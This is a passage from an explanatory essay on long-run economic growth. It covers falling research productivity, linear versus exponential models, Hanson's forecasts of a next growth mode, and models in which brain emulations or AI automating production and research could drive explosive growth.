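Here *δ* is a constant, and *φ* measures how existing technology affects the next discovery. Dividing by *A* gives a growth rate of *δ* · *L* · *A*^(*φ* − 1). If *φ* is 1, the growth rate is proportional to the number of researchers, so ten times as many researchers should produce ten times the growth rate. If *φ* is below 1, each advance makes the next percentage gain harder, and growth stays constant only if the number of researchers grows at (1 − *φ*) times the growth rate of technology.

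*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) looks for the same pattern in particular industries, products and firms, where national peculiarities matter less. It defines research productivity as the growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers. Doubling the density of computer chips on the usual schedule takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, so research productivity there is less than 6 percent of what it was. For the United States as a whole, according to a passage that Warsh quotes in *The great productivity stagnation*, research productivity halves every 13 years, so research effort has to double in that time to keep growth constant.

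*Exponential growth is the baseline*, from The Roots of Progress, reports an objection by Scott Alexander of Slate Star Codex. If American growth had risen in proportion to the number of researchers since 1930, it would now be 50 percent a year and the average income would be $50 million. He thinks nobody should have expected that, so constant growth from exponentially rising effort should be the default assumption. The Roots of Progress adds that ideas that are harder to find need not slow growth, because a growing economy can pay for more research by reinvesting a constant share of its output.

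In the United States, research effort would have to double every 13 years to keep growth steady, but an economy growing by 3 percent a year takes about 23 years to double. Research would therefore need a rising share of the country's people and money. That was possible while research was a tiny activity, but the share can't rise forever.

The result rules out the simplest version of Kremer's theory, in which growth is proportional to the number of possible inventors. His version in which ideas get harder to find can still explain steady growth, but it implies that growth will eventually slow if the number of researchers grows more slowly.

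Hanson proposed a balance between using up easy ideas and exploring more of them, and something like it seems to have held in the United States for over a century. The balance was not automatic if it depended on research growing faster than the economy. But Hanson thinks most innovators work outside laboratories. If so, counting researchers misses them, and the balance may be less fragile than it appears from the figures.

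Someone who doubts that growth follows a simple law could call the balance luck. More people went to university, more countries trained scientists, and research took a larger share of the workforce, all at about the speed needed to make up for research problems getting harder. Steady growth would then have resulted from several trends that could each have gone differently.

### Constant amounts instead of constant percentages

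The growth rate of income also hides the disagreement over whether productivity grows by constant percentages or, as Philippon claims, by constant amounts.

Callum Jones and colleagues tested this by fitting two models to American productivity between 1947 and 1983 and using them to predict productivity up to 2019. The model that assumed constant percentage growth gave predictions that were far too high, while the one that added a constant amount each year came close. If productivity in 1947 is set to 1, it rose by about 0.025 a year, which was 2.5 percent at first. After 40 years productivity had doubled, so the same addition was 1.25 percent, and after 60 years it was 1 percent.

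They ran a longer comparison on data from 1890 to 2022. At regular intervals, each model forecast productivity ten years ahead, using only earlier data to estimate the current trend. Until about 1960, the results didn't favour either model. By 2022, the estimated probability of the additive model was close to 100 percent, even when the researchers started with a strong presumption against it. They also found that in 23 countries the exponential model's ten-year forecast errors were 30 to 60 percent larger.

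That near-certainty comes from comparing only two models. The researchers acknowledge that they could not reject a model in which productivity curves upwards more gently than an exponential. They claim only that a straight line is a useful approximation.

A linear model of growth also needs breaks to fit the data. The yearly addition to American productivity more than tripled between the 1930s and 1950, then stayed roughly constant. Philippon also found two earlier breaks, close to when Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that English productivity growth sped up. *is growth linear not exponential*, a discussion of Philippon's work, finds the twentieth-century evidence compelling but notes that over longer periods productivity clearly grows faster than any single straight line.

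This gives another kind of history in jumps, in which the percentage growth rate rises at each break and then slowly declines. American incomes fit this pattern surprisingly well. Their growth rates were 1.8 and 1.6 percent before 1950, then 2.5, 1.9 and little more than 1 percent. These figures could reflect random variation around a constant rate, or two periods of slowing growth with a break between them. Investment in machines and buildings lets income grow faster than productivity, so income growth slows less than productivity growth.

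Additive growth also changes what falling research productivity means. If a fixed number of researchers added the same amount to technology every year, their contribution to the percentage growth rate would halve each time technology doubled. Bloom's measure would fall even though nobody had become less inventive. But the number of researchers has grown, so constant additions would still mean that each researcher adds less, unless most innovation happens outside formal research.

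It is hard to tell from the farming era whether this pattern is older. Callum Jones and colleagues calculate that when growth is 2 percent a year and random errors are about 1 percent, it takes around ten years to tell the two models apart clearly. That time is inversely proportional to the growth rate, so at 0.2 percent a year, roughly the rate of English productivity growth after 1600, it would be a century, and at farming rates several centuries, even if historians could measure productivity to within 1 percent.

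### The claim that change has been slowing

The geographer Danny Dorling thinks the slowdown goes well beyond productivity. In *The Pace of Change*, Dorling (2020) argues that it is easy to find earlier decades when change was faster. He is answering Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, who told an audience at Davos in 2018 that change had never been so fast and would never be so slow again. Dorling's grandparents' generation saw the first aeroplane, the nuclear bomb and the moon landing, while the Boeing 747 was already half a century old when he wrote.

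Examples like these have the same weakness as lists of milestones, since someone else could choose antibiotics and the Internet and reach another conclusion. The economist Benjamin Jones, whom Dorling quotes, provides better evidence. He found that the average age at which innovators began to make active contributions rose from 23 to 31 over the twentieth century. If people have to learn more before they can contribute, they have fewer years left for discovery. That would help to explain why research productivity falls, and the problem would get worse as knowledge grows.

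Dorling suspects that the great age of discovery is on its downward slope. His evidence fits falling percentage growth, but it doesn't show that people add less each year in absolute terms. In 2020 he also doubted that AI would be revolutionary, because he had heard the same promise at least four times in his life. Progress in AI since then has made this a poor argument for expecting the slowdown to last.

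### Whether automation sped up after 1999

If a new growth mode starts small inside the old economy, faster automation of jobs could be one sign of it. Hanson did not expect automation to speed up. In a post reprinted in Afflictor's *We Remain A Very Long Way From Being Able To Automate All*, he argued that some jobs need machines only slightly better than today's while others need machines many thousands of times better, so even exponential progress in machines would displace workers slowly and steadily.

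Scholl and Hanson (2019), in *Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis*, checked this with data from O*NET, an American database of occupations. The data included 1,505 expert reports on how automated 832 types of job were between 1999 and 2019. They asked whether average automation had risen, whether the kinds of job being automated had changed, and whether automation was associated with changes in pay or employment.

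Twenty-five ordinary features of a job explained about 55 percent of the variation in how automated it was. The best predictor was whether the speed of equipment set the pace of the work. Neither these relationships nor the average level of reported automation changed over the twenty years. Jobs that became more automated did not tend to lose workers or pay. The main change was that job features became more suitable for automation, enough to raise it by about a third of a standard deviation.

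The study is a fair test of whether automation had changed in kind, but a weak test of whether it had increased. Hanson admits in Overcoming Bias' *Automation* that the experts' standards may have drifted. Someone who called an office with spreadsheets highly automated in 1999 might have called the same office barely automated in 2019. Automation could then have risen a great deal while the ratings stayed flat. The study also had fewer than two reports per job on average, so it provides little information about how any particular job changed.

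Other evidence is mixed. An article from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics followed occupations that writers on automation often cite as threatened, and found little sign that job losses had sped up since 1999. *New Frontiers* (2023), a study of American work from 1940 to 2018, distinguishes inventions that replace workers from those that make them more useful. It found that the first kind had reduced demand for labour more strongly over the last four decades, while the second kind had not raised it any more strongly. This could make automation harder on workers without making the economy grow faster. In May 2025, Hanson added a note to *No Recent Automation Revolution*, on Overcoming Bias, saying that, according to Scholl, five more years of data had not changed their results much.

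## What past jumps suggest about the date and size of a next one

Hanson forecast another jump by assuming that it would resemble past ones in how many times the economy doubled beforehand and how much faster it grew afterwards. Years later, he found no sign that automation was speeding up, but his forecast had not depended on one.

### How fast the next economy would grow

In IEEE Spectrum, Hanson wrote that earlier jumps had made growth between 60 and 250 times faster. A similar jump would cut today's 15-year doubling time to between about three weeks and three months. Hanson expected even faster growth, with the world economy doubling in "somewhere from a week to a month".

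Hanson doesn't explain the difference in the article, but it probably comes from his preferred model from 2000, in which industry's underlying doubling time is 6.3 years. Dividing that by 60 and by 250 gives 38 days and 9 days, close to the published range. But this mixes two estimates, because the factor of 60 is based on the 15-year figure and would be about 140 with 6.3 years. In the 2000 paper, Hanson uses 6.3 years throughout and gets a next doubling time of 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks, depending on whether the new speed-up matches the one that began farming, foraging or industry. If the true industrial figure is 15 years, dividing by 60 and by 250 gives a range of three weeks to three months instead.

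Hanson called his result a "remarkably precise estimate", but his other model, a sum of four exponentials, gives next doubling times of 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years. The 1- and 4-year figures come from treating the unexplained 58-year mode as a separate era. Since the two models fit almost equally well, the data are consistent with a next doubling time anywhere from about nine days to four years.

Even four years would be far outside modern experience. When a reader of Econlib (2008) asked what monthly doubling could mean, the economist Arnold Kling answered that the world would produce twice as much "real stuff" each month as the month before. He agreed that this was ridiculously fast by today's standards, but said that the growth of the past 50 years was also ridiculously fast by the standards of 1500.

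### Counting doublings to find a date

Hanson estimated the date of the next jump by counting how many times the economy had doubled in each era. In 2008 he counted nine doublings for foraging, seven for farming and ten so far for industry. If eras last for similar numbers of doublings, he wrote, the next jump seems already overdue. Animal brains doubled in size 16 times before humans appeared, and if industry also lasts 16 doublings, the jump comes by about 2075. Six more doublings at 15 years each would take until 2098, so the earlier date seems to assume that growth is still speeding up, as it is in his preferred model.

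His paper from 2000 contains more dates, because there he tried two models and two ways of counting:

| What stays the same from era to era | Model | Dates from human eras | Date from the brain era |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doublings of world product | Four exponentials | 1963, 2032, 2066 | 2162 |
| Doublings of world product | CES | 1976, 1996 | 2072 |
| Doublings of the dominant mode | CES | 2067, 2075 | 2120 |

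The last row follows from the CES model, in which farming took over in 4856 BCE and industry in 2020. Farming's own contribution doubled every 909 years, or about 7.6 times between those dates. If industry also doubles 7.6 times, at 6.3 years each, the next jump comes after 48 years, in about 2067. With a doubling time of 15 years, it would come in the 2130s. At the recent pace of world growth, a doubling takes more than 20 years, so the dates in this row look too early even if the rule behind them is right.

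Three of the dates had passed before Hanson published them, so they are not failed forecasts. They do show that eras don't last a fixed number of doublings, since industry had already gone through more doublings than either farming or foraging. A long wait also doesn't have to mean that the next jump is close. If every doubling carries the same unknown chance of ending an era, ten doublings without a jump are evidence that the chance is low.

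Hanson's estimated date also shifted when he changed his method. In June 1998, he suggested in a mailing-list message, *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998), that a jump would come within about 50 years and bring a doubling time between one month and four years. The same month, he published *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson 1998), which used a different model, based on the supply of and demand for investment. In that paper, historical trends put the switch to fast growth roughly a century and a half away.

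### A transition that takes a few years

To show what a jump might look like, Hanson worked out an example in which it first becomes noticeable in 2041. The growth rate that year is 6 percent higher than before, for example 5.3 percent instead of 5 percent. By 2047, the economy has grown by a larger factor than it did between two million BCE and 2040.

This speed follows from the CES formula. In the model, the industrial transition takes about 430 years. In Hanson's example, both the old and the new mode grow about 140 times faster than their counterparts in the industrial transition, so a transition of the same shape takes about three years. If the new mode displaced the old one as sharply as farming displaced foraging, the transition would take about six weeks.

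The 2008 article describes much the same course. Output doubles within a year by the third year, then perhaps grows a million-fold over the next two years. In his later Overcoming Bias post on factories, Hanson describes the economy doubling every month or faster within five years. The new era would then last only about a year, because at one doubling a month the economy would go through as many doublings in that time as in a typical era.

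Hanson puts the assumptions in that post as a series of "what if" questions. He also became less confident as he revised the paper. In May 2000 he found it "hard to escape the conclusion" that the world economy would likely change dramatically within a century. Cold Takes quotes a later version with "could" in place of "will likely". By December, he claimed in the abstract only that the pattern he had found "weakly suggests" a new mode within the next century. He thought the forecasts fantastic, but pointed out that a correct forecast of farming or industry would have seemed just as fantastic beforehand.

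### What two jumps can support

The essay *Phase transitions and AGI*, on the forum LessWrong, works out how much one can learn from so few cases. It assumes that each doubling is equally likely to end an era, begins with no opinion about how likely that is, and uses Hanson's counts of 8.9 doublings for foraging and 7.5 for farming, with 10 so far for industry. These assumptions lead to a short formula:

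chance that industry lasts at least *k* more doublings = (26.4/(26.4 + *k*))²

The number 26.4 is the sum of all the doublings so far, and the power is 2 because two eras have ended. At 20 years per doubling, the chance of a jump is then 14 percent within two more doublings, or 40 years, and about 25 percent within four, or 80 years. It passes one half after 11 doublings, or about 220 years. The essay also gives a simpler estimate, which it calls rather optimistic, of a 10 percent chance per doubling. The chance of a jump would then pass one half after seven doublings.

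All these figures depend on the assumption about how eras end. The essay also tries a Pareto distribution, under which a few eras last for a huge number of doublings. The chance of a jump within two doublings then falls to about 5 percent, and the halfway point moves to roughly 175 doublings. That much growth would multiply the economy by more than the number of atoms in the Earth. This is a good reason to prefer the first assumption, but it comes from physics and could not have come from the historical record.

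The predicted size of the next jump is no better supported than its date. Hanson's estimate that farming sped up growth 250-fold requires a foraging era of two million years. According to the essay, that era may have begun only about 200,000 years ago, in which case farming sped up growth about 25-fold. A 25-fold jump today would cut the doubling time to about seven months. If Zahid and colleagues are right about foragers after the ice age, farming only doubled the growth rate, and a similar jump today would halve the doubling time.

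Hanson also chose his eras in hindsight. Somebody living in 1000 BCE might have listed writing and cities as great transitions. Counting only changes that had a lasting effect on the growth rate is sensible, but nobody can do that until long after the changes happen. A reader who commented on the essay went further and objected to the word "phase", which makes three periods with perhaps unrelated causes sound like the results of one law.

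To test the method on the past, suppose someone in 1700 had known Hanson's figures for foraging and for the start of farming, and had expected the next jump to be like the only one so far. The farming economy would have had to double 8.9 times, which puts the jump at around AD 3200. The new doubling time would have been 3.6 years. The date is about 1,400 years too late, though the error is only about one and a half doublings. The doubling time is too short by a factor of four, or less than two if the 6.3-year figure is correct. This isn't bad for a forecast from a single case, but it is one success at most, and it relies on figures that Hanson fitted to data running up to 2000.

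### Why there can't be many more jumps

If jumps kept following the past pattern, the gaps between them would soon shrink to almost nothing. With nine doublings per era and a growth rate that rises 100-fold each time, the industrial era lasts 135 years, the next one about 16 months, the one after that five days, and the one after that little more than an hour. All the eras after industry add up to less than 17 months, and output becomes infinite at the end of them. Roodman points out that Hanson's method, although it uses only exponential growth, leads to a singularity if applied repeatedly.

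Something must therefore stop the sequence, and physical limits are the obvious candidate. Humanity uses energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, while the Earth receives roughly 174,000 terawatts of sunlight. If energy use rose in step with output and doubled every two weeks, it would match all that sunlight after 13 doublings, or six months. Output can become less energy-intensive, and people could collect sunlight in space, but efficiency or collection would have to improve at the same pace to make much difference.

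Even if the next mode doubled the economy only every two years and lasted for twenty doublings, more than any era so far, it would be over in forty years. Hanson doubts that many faster modes could follow, and expects the economy to reach fundamental limits within a few decades at most. He also allows that the economy may already be close to a limit on growth rates, in which case there will be no further jump.

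Resource limits matter even without another jump in growth. Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* cites Ian Morris's remark that the world can't simply make its present economy 30 times bigger, because there aren't enough of the resources it now uses. An economy that grows by 3.5 percent a year reaches that size in a century, so even ordinary growth would have to slow down unless people greatly changed how they produce things.

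### What a forecast of no jump assumes

Hanson wrote in 2008 that it would be foolish to expect every pattern to continue, but also "pretty foolish to ignore the patterns we see". Forecasters who ignore the past jumps usually extrapolate from the growth of recent decades instead. Christiano argues in *Hyperbolic growth* that this is the more speculative choice, because having lived through one trend is no reason to project it indefinitely. He expects the world economy to be doubling every few years within 20 to 80 years.

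Extrapolating the recent trend is also a debatable choice, because the steady growth of the past two centuries is an exception in the long record. If Jones and colleagues are right that productivity rises by constant amounts, its percentage growth rate was bound to fall. Roodman adds that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation, such as the European Enlightenment, but that it is "impossible to be sure" whether the present one will.

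This reply is effective against someone who is certain that growth will stay near 3 percent for centuries. It is much weaker against someone who only doubts that a jump will come in the next few decades, because the calculation from two past eras also implies that a jump that soon is unlikely. It also doesn't support a doubling time of two weeks in particular.

### The coming century under each view

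Karnofsky says his expectation of explosive growth would not weaken very much if better data ruled out continuous acceleration. Hanson's modes also imply a dramatic speed-up this century, followed fairly soon by fundamental limits, although some of Hanson's dates could put the change in the next century. Karnofsky admits that extending a series of modes is less straightforward than extending a curve, because there is no strong reason for the modes to follow any pattern in their timing or size, but he treats Hanson's projection as a reasonable best guess. Even without continuous acceleration, there would still be theoretical arguments that new technology could cause explosive growth, but they would no longer be supported by a past that seemed to work in the same way.

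The two views differ more about how growth speeds up than about how fast it eventually becomes. On a smooth hyperbolic path with Roodman's estimate of *B*, growth passes 10 percent a year about 18 years before the formula gives infinite output, and 30 percent about six years before. In Hanson's model, the economy takes about three years to go from ordinary growth to doubling every year.

Davidson compares continuous acceleration with two other positions. In what he calls the standard story, income per person in the leading countries keeps growing by about 2 percent a year until 2100. In the explosive story, the long acceleration resumes. World growth took more than six thousand years to rise from 0.03 to 0.3 percent a year, then about five hundred to reach 3 percent, so a simple extrapolation takes it to 30 percent within decades. The third position is that we don't know how growth will change,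 because growth rates have risen greatly before, nobody fully understands why, and 120 years of steady growth are too few to rule out another rise.

Economists in one survey favoured the standard story. Their average forecast for growth in income per person up to 2100 was 2.1 percent a year, and each gave at least a 90 percent chance that growth would stay below 5 percent. But the survey showed them growth figures only for the twentieth century and didn't ask about extreme outcomes. Davidson gives the standard story more weight for the near future, where its data are better, and the explosive story more weight for the more distant future. He finds explosive growth by 2100 plausible but far from certain. He also considers stagnation highly plausible, because the number of researchers will probably grow more slowly as population growth slows.

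## How brain emulations or AI could raise the growth rate

Machines that could do people's work would make up for a shortage of new researchers, and they are the most likely cause of another jump in the growth rate. Their effect depends on how much of the work they can do, what they cost to build, and whether they also take over research.

### Why the cause would have to affect nearly everything

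In his 1998 paper on investment, Hanson argued that a single technology could make the whole economy grow very fast only if it raised the return on the worst project that anyone still funds, so it would have to improve almost every kind of investment. Improving a few excellent projects would not be enough, because competition removes the extra profit. If a new technique makes one kind of factory twice as profitable, investors race to build such factories first and start so early that the gain disappears. Even nearly free electricity generation would change little at first, because most of what consumers pay is for transporting the power. Hanson doubted at the time that any single technology could meet this condition.

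Ten years later he proposed a candidate in IEEE Spectrum. He pointed out that wages make up about two-thirds of all income in rich countries, and that much of the rest pays for labour indirectly. Manufacturing accounted for less than 10 percent of American output, so even if factories cost nothing to run, the country could produce only about 11 percent more.

By the same arithmetic, free labour would only triple output, so the size of the wage bill can't be the whole explanation. Labour also grows differently from other inputs. A company with enough money can build a second factory in a few years, but a country can't use its savings to double its adult population. Each extra machine therefore adds less output, because there are only so many people to run the machines. If savings could buy workers too, this limit would disappear.

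Hanson also had to explain why centuries of automation have not already caused a jump. He pictures all tasks as a landscape, with the most human ones on high ground and a sea covering those that machines do better. The water rises as machines improve. People keep the tasks on dry land, and these often become more valuable, as the work of car designers did when factories began to mass-produce cars. But if the land includes a wide plateau, a slight rise in the water can flood all of it, and machines quickly take over a large share of human work.

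### Copying a brain

Hanson expects such a plateau if the cheapest intelligent machines are whole-brain emulations, because a copy of a human brain would be about as good as a person at most tasks. Engineers would scan a particular brain in enough detail to record the location and type of every part of every neuron, combine the scan with models of how each type of part turns incoming signals into outgoing ones, and run the result on a computer. If the scan and the models were accurate enough, the program would respond to any input as the original brain would, even if nobody had a theory of intelligence.

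Hanson guessed that the first emulation might cost many billions of dollars, its first copy millions, and its millionth copy thousands or less. One emulation could spend years learning a trade, and its owners could then copy it as often as they liked.

He gave three reasons why an economy with such workers would grow faster. Making a machine worker takes much less time than raising and educating a person, which could easily double or quadruple the growth rate. Computing gets cheaper much faster than the economy grows, so the cost of workers would fall at that pace. A faster-growing economy would also use more computers and spend more on developing them, so they would improve even faster.

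Quadrupling the growth rate would cut a 15-year doubling time to a little under four years. The falling cost of computing would shorten it further. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) describes a 2001 model by Hanson in which machine intelligence raises growth from 4.3 percent a year to about 40 percent, roughly the rate at which computing improves. The economy would then double about every two years.

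In his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, Hanson imagines an economy of emulations that doubles every month or so. This is close to the rate he had inferred from past jumps, but more than 20 times as fast as growth in his 2001 model. The extra speed would have to come from feedback between growth and better computers, whose strength his 2008 article doesn't estimate, or from factories that can reproduce themselves within weeks. The typical emulation in the book thinks roughly a thousand times as fast as a person, so an era of one or two years would seem to it like one or two thousand years.

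Researchers are still far from emulating a human brain. When Hanson wrote his article, the Blue Brain project had modelled about 10,000 neurons from a rat. He expected computers and scanners to be ready within a few decades, and models of every type of neuron part to take longer. Scanning has since advanced. In October 2024, the FlyWire consortium published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections. In April 2025, the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain, with some 200,000 cells and 500 million connections. But a human brain has about 86 billion neurons and takes up more than a million cubic millimetres.

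The models lag behind, as Hanson expected. Philip Shiu and colleagues simulated the fly's brain with very simple artificial neurons and correctly predicted many of the cells that take part in feeding and grooming. But a wiring diagram alone doesn't show how strong each connection is or how it changes with experience. Biologists have had the wiring diagram for the 302 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans* since 1986, but they still can't reproduce all of the worm's behaviour.

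Hanson thought in 2008 that copying the brain was the best chance of advanced machine intelligence within a century. AI that learns from data has since advanced much faster than brain emulation, and most later growth models don't specify which kind of machine does the work. The kind of machine would affect how fast a jump happens. An emulation would reach human level at most tasks at about the same time, while other AI may be far ahead of people at some tasks and well behind at others, so it would reach human level across tasks more gradually.

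### Building workers out of output

Suppose machines do all the work, and the economy can build more of them from its own output. If people save a share *s* of output, each unit of capital produces *q* units of output a year, and a share *d* of the capital wears out, then

*g* = *s* · *q* − *d*

*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) describes output per unit of capital, *q*, in such an economy as the number of machines a machine can build in a year. If 30 percent of output is saved, 5 percent of capital wears out each year and *q* is 0.33, output grows about 5 percent a year and doubles in about 14 years. If *q* rises to 3, output grows 85 percent a year and doubles in about 10 months.

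Saving alone could not keep today's economy growing at even the lower of these rates. With a fixed number of workers and the same technology, doubling all machines and buildings would raise output by only about a quarter, so *q* would fall as capital accumulated. In an economy of machine workers, *q* stays constant because doubling the capital also doubles the workforce.

How high *q* could be depends mainly on the price of a machine worker. Erdil and Besiroglu put it at about $15,000, the cost of enough hardware to match one estimate of the brain's computing, 10¹⁵ operations a second. This assumes software as efficient as a brain, and it leaves out the bodies that machines would need for physical work. Combined with their figures for the American economy, a price of $15,000 is low enough for growth of 30 percent a year if people save a fifth of output, even if technology stands still. Their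 formula gives the following results with 30 percent saved and 5 percent wearing out:

| Price of a machine worker | Output per unit of capital (*q*) | Growth, % a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 0.4 | 7 | 10 years |
| $15,000 | 1.5 | 40 | 21 months |
| $5,600 | 3 | 85 | 10 months |
| $1,000 | 10 | 295 | 3 months |

For output to double every month, the price would have to fall to about $230.

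Machine workers would be worth buying long before they were this cheap. Trammell and Korinek show that firms start to build them once a machine worker earns as much as other equipment of the same price. With Erdil and Besiroglu's figures for the United States, $70 trillion of capital and 165 million workers, this happens when a machine that can do everything an average worker does costs almost $1 million. If the price then halved every two years, it would take about 12 years to fall to $15,000. Growth would speed up gradually over those years, but 12 years is short enough to count as a jump.

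The same result offers a mechanism for Hanson's idea that a new growth mode becomes possible only when the economy reaches a certain size or level of technology. Even if the price of machine workers never fell, rising wages would eventually make them profitable.

Land and raw materials would hold growth back, but perhaps not by much. Trammell and Korinek note that natural resources earn less than 5 percent of income. In a version of their model with a fixed amount of land, long-run growth equals the rate of technological progress divided by the share of income that goes to inputs people can't accumulate. Today that share is about two-thirds and goes mostly to labour, so progress of 1.3 percent a year produces growth in income per person of about 2 percent. If machines replaced labour and land were the only such input left, with a 5 percent share, the same progress would produce growth of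 26 percent a year.

### When machines also do the research

In all these examples, growth rises to a new rate and stays there as long as technology improves at its old pace or not at all, which would be a jump of the kind Hanson describes. Automated research could instead bring back continuous acceleration. Davidson argues that it would restore the feedback in Kremer's model, which ended when birth rates fell, because output would pay for more AI systems instead of more people, and those systems would produce the ideas that raise output further.

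Whether growth then accelerates depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Let *r* be the percentage by which technology eventually improves when research effort rises by 1 percent. Let *β* be the percentage by which output rises when the stock of machines, including machine workers, grows by 1 percent. If output doubles and people spend the gain on twice as many machines and twice as much research, output eventually grows by a further factor of 2^(*β* + *r*). Each round is larger than the last if

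*β* + *r* > 1

Using the measurements by Bloom and colleagues, Erdil and Besiroglu put *r* at about 0.32 for the American economy. If copying every factory and every machine worker by itself doubles output, *β* is 1, and each doubling of these inputs raises output to about 2.5 times its previous level. If *β* is only 0.6, output rises to 1.9 times its previous level, and growth gradually slows. Growth accelerates when *β* is above 0.68, so it can accelerate even if land and other fixed inputs matter a good deal.

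This result requires machines in production as well as in research. If production still needed people, *r* alone would have to exceed 1 to get the same result. Trammell and Korinek calculate that with an *r* of one-third, automating research would raise long-run growth in technology only from a third of the population growth rate to half of it.

In their review of the evidence, however, *r* differs greatly from one field to another:

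| Field | Estimate of *r* | Eventual effect of doubling research effort |
|---|---|---|
| US economy | about 1/3 | technology improves by 26% |
| US economy, allowing for a fall in average researcher ability | about 3/5 | technology improves by 52% |
| AI software | above 1 | technology more than doubles |
| Semiconductors | about 5 | technology improves 32-fold |

Adjusting for ability matters because the research workforce has grown by adding people who are less talented on average, whereas companies could run many copies of their best AI system. The semiconductor figure is probably too high because it was calculated as if discoveries in other industries contributed nothing to progress in chips.

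Even a low *r* would allow a temporary surge in growth. Trammell and Korinek estimate that with software as efficient as the brain, the stock of Nvidia chips in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, which is as many as there are human researchers in the world. That capacity had doubled about every ten months for six years. With an *r* of one-third, a tenfold rise in research effort would eventually make technology about 2.2 times as productive, and then growth would slow again. But the surge might last long enough for the researchers to automate the rest of the economy.

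### How the feedback loops combine

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model an economy in which research in each sector helps research in the others. Better software helps engineers design chips, for instance, and better chips run more software. Higher output also pays for more research in every sector. Growth becomes explosive, meaning it keeps accelerating, if these technological and economic feedback loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

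Feedback loops that are each too weak to make progress accelerate can do so together. As a simplified example, suppose a 10 percent improvement in AI software helps researchers find a further 8 percent, which leads to another 6.4 percent, and so on. The improvements shrink, and simply adding them up gives 50 percent. Now suppose the first 10 percent also leads to better chips and higher profits, which bring another 3 percent of software improvement. Each round then brings 11 percent for every 10 percent in the round before, and progress accelerates.

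Davidson and colleagues matched a simple simulation to trends in AI progress. When they fully automate software research but only 5 percent of the work in other sectors, simulated output reaches infinity within six years. Growth would be extremely fast well before that point, though the infinity, like Roodman's date of 2047, is not a literal forecast.

Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* puts the odds that each loop could sustain acceleration on its own at roughly 50 percent for AI that improves software, 65 percent for AI that improves chip technology, and 80 percent for AI that helps produce more chips. The loops with the best odds are probably also the slowest, because they involve factories. A companion article, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, finds that AI software has probably been improving faster than the number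 of people working on it has grown. If so, the first systems able to do all AI research might lead to far better ones within months, without additional computing power.

These forecasts are sensitive to small errors. In the simplified example, progress would die out if chips and profits contributed 1.9 percent but accelerate if they contributed 2.1 percent. Nobody can measure such feedbacks that precisely, especially in an economy that doesn't exist yet. The estimates of *r* are also based on human researchers, and automated ones might run into diminishing returns sooner or later than people do. Erdil and Besiroglu think widespread automation followed by growth above 30 percent a year is about as likely as not this century, but they warn against much confidence in that estimate because it applies the models far outside the conditions that economists have tested.

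Davidson found that most theories that try to explain constant growth also need one parameter to have an exact value. Growth accelerates if the value is slightly higher and fades if it is slightly lower. He thinks there is about a 75 percent chance that recent growth was steady because the population grew exponentially, which will not continue. One theory he reviewed, by Pietro Peretto, avoids this requirement because new firms keep spreading research more thinly, but it implies that banning new firms would make output infinite. An economy of machines would also need some balancing force, or a physical limit, to settle at the constant growth rate that Hanson expects.

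### Tasks that machines can't do

Machines may be able to do most work but not all of it. Jones and Tonetti modelled an economy in which automation gradually spreads through both production and research. Growth speeds up, but very slowly, because the remaining human tasks act as "weak links" that hold back the rest. In what seems to be an earlier version of their paper, they calculated that output would be only 4 percent higher by 2040 than without the speed-up, and 19 percent higher by 2060. Between those dates, the speed-up adds about two-thirds of a percentage point to annual growth.

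Weak links limit how far output can rise, but they don't determine how fast it rises. Suppose machines can do 90 percent of all tasks at almost no cost, and every product still needs the other 10 percent in fixed proportion. If all workers move to the remaining tasks, ten times as many people do them, so output can rise tenfold. That is growth of 26 percent a year if the rise takes a decade, but only 2.3 percent a year, which would look ordinary, if it takes a century.

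Tasks usually aren't needed in completely fixed proportions, which raises the limit. In the task model that Trammell and Korinek describe, moderate flexibility (an elasticity of substitution of one half) raises it from tenfold to a hundredfold. If machines take over 1 percent of the remaining human tasks each year, long-run growth in this model is about 2 percent. If they take over 20 percent each year, growth is about 45 percent, provided people can build machines quickly enough to keep up.

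The dispute is largely about the pace of automation. Jones and Tonetti fitted their model to past automation and found that growth accelerates slowly. Davidson and colleagues found that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. The historical record supports the slower pace, but it comes from machines that each did a narrow range of tasks, so it would be a poor guide to machines that could learn almost any job.

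People may keep some jobs because customers want a person to do them. Trammell and Korinek mention childcare, sport, the arts and religious services. If most spending moved to such services, measured growth could slow even while factories doubled their output every few months.

### The time it takes to build and test things

The formula for growth with machine workers assumes that savings turn into working machines at once. In reality a chip factory takes years to build. If there is a delay of *T* years between paying for a machine and using it, the formula becomes

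*g* = *s* · *q* · e^(−*gT*) − *d*

The extra factor appears because people paid for today's new machines earlier, when the economy was smaller. In the example with 85 percent growth, a two-year delay reduces growth to about 38 percent a year, and a five-year delay to about 23 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu find that delays reduce growth only slightly, but in their calculation part of each investment pays off immediately.

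Even with a five-year delay, the economy would grow several times as fast as today. But delays make a one-month doubling time much harder to believe. If machines took a year to arrive, the economy would double 12 times between payment and delivery, so each unit of capital would have to produce about 4,000 times as much as it would need to without the delay. Hanson's forecast therefore depends on factories being able to build more factories within weeks.

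Research has delays of its own. Ten thousand virtual biologists can design a trial in an afternoon, but they can't speed up a study that has to follow patients for five years. Trammell and Korinek point out that if experiments have to follow one another, adding researchers raises the rate of progress only up to a ceiling. Discoveries may also depend on what people learn by making and using things, and that information grows only as fast as the economy does. And companies may invest less in research if rivals replace each invention within weeks, leaving little time to profit from it.

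Governments could slow growth further by restricting AI or by requiring human approval for its decisions. Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation could prevent explosive growth, but that it would probably take lasting global cooperation. Countries that allowed faster growth would gain a large advantage over the others, and as training AI gets cheaper, governments would have to control more and more people. A country that held out for ten years would still delay its own growth by that long, which matters a great deal for when a jump occurs.

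### One project or the whole economy

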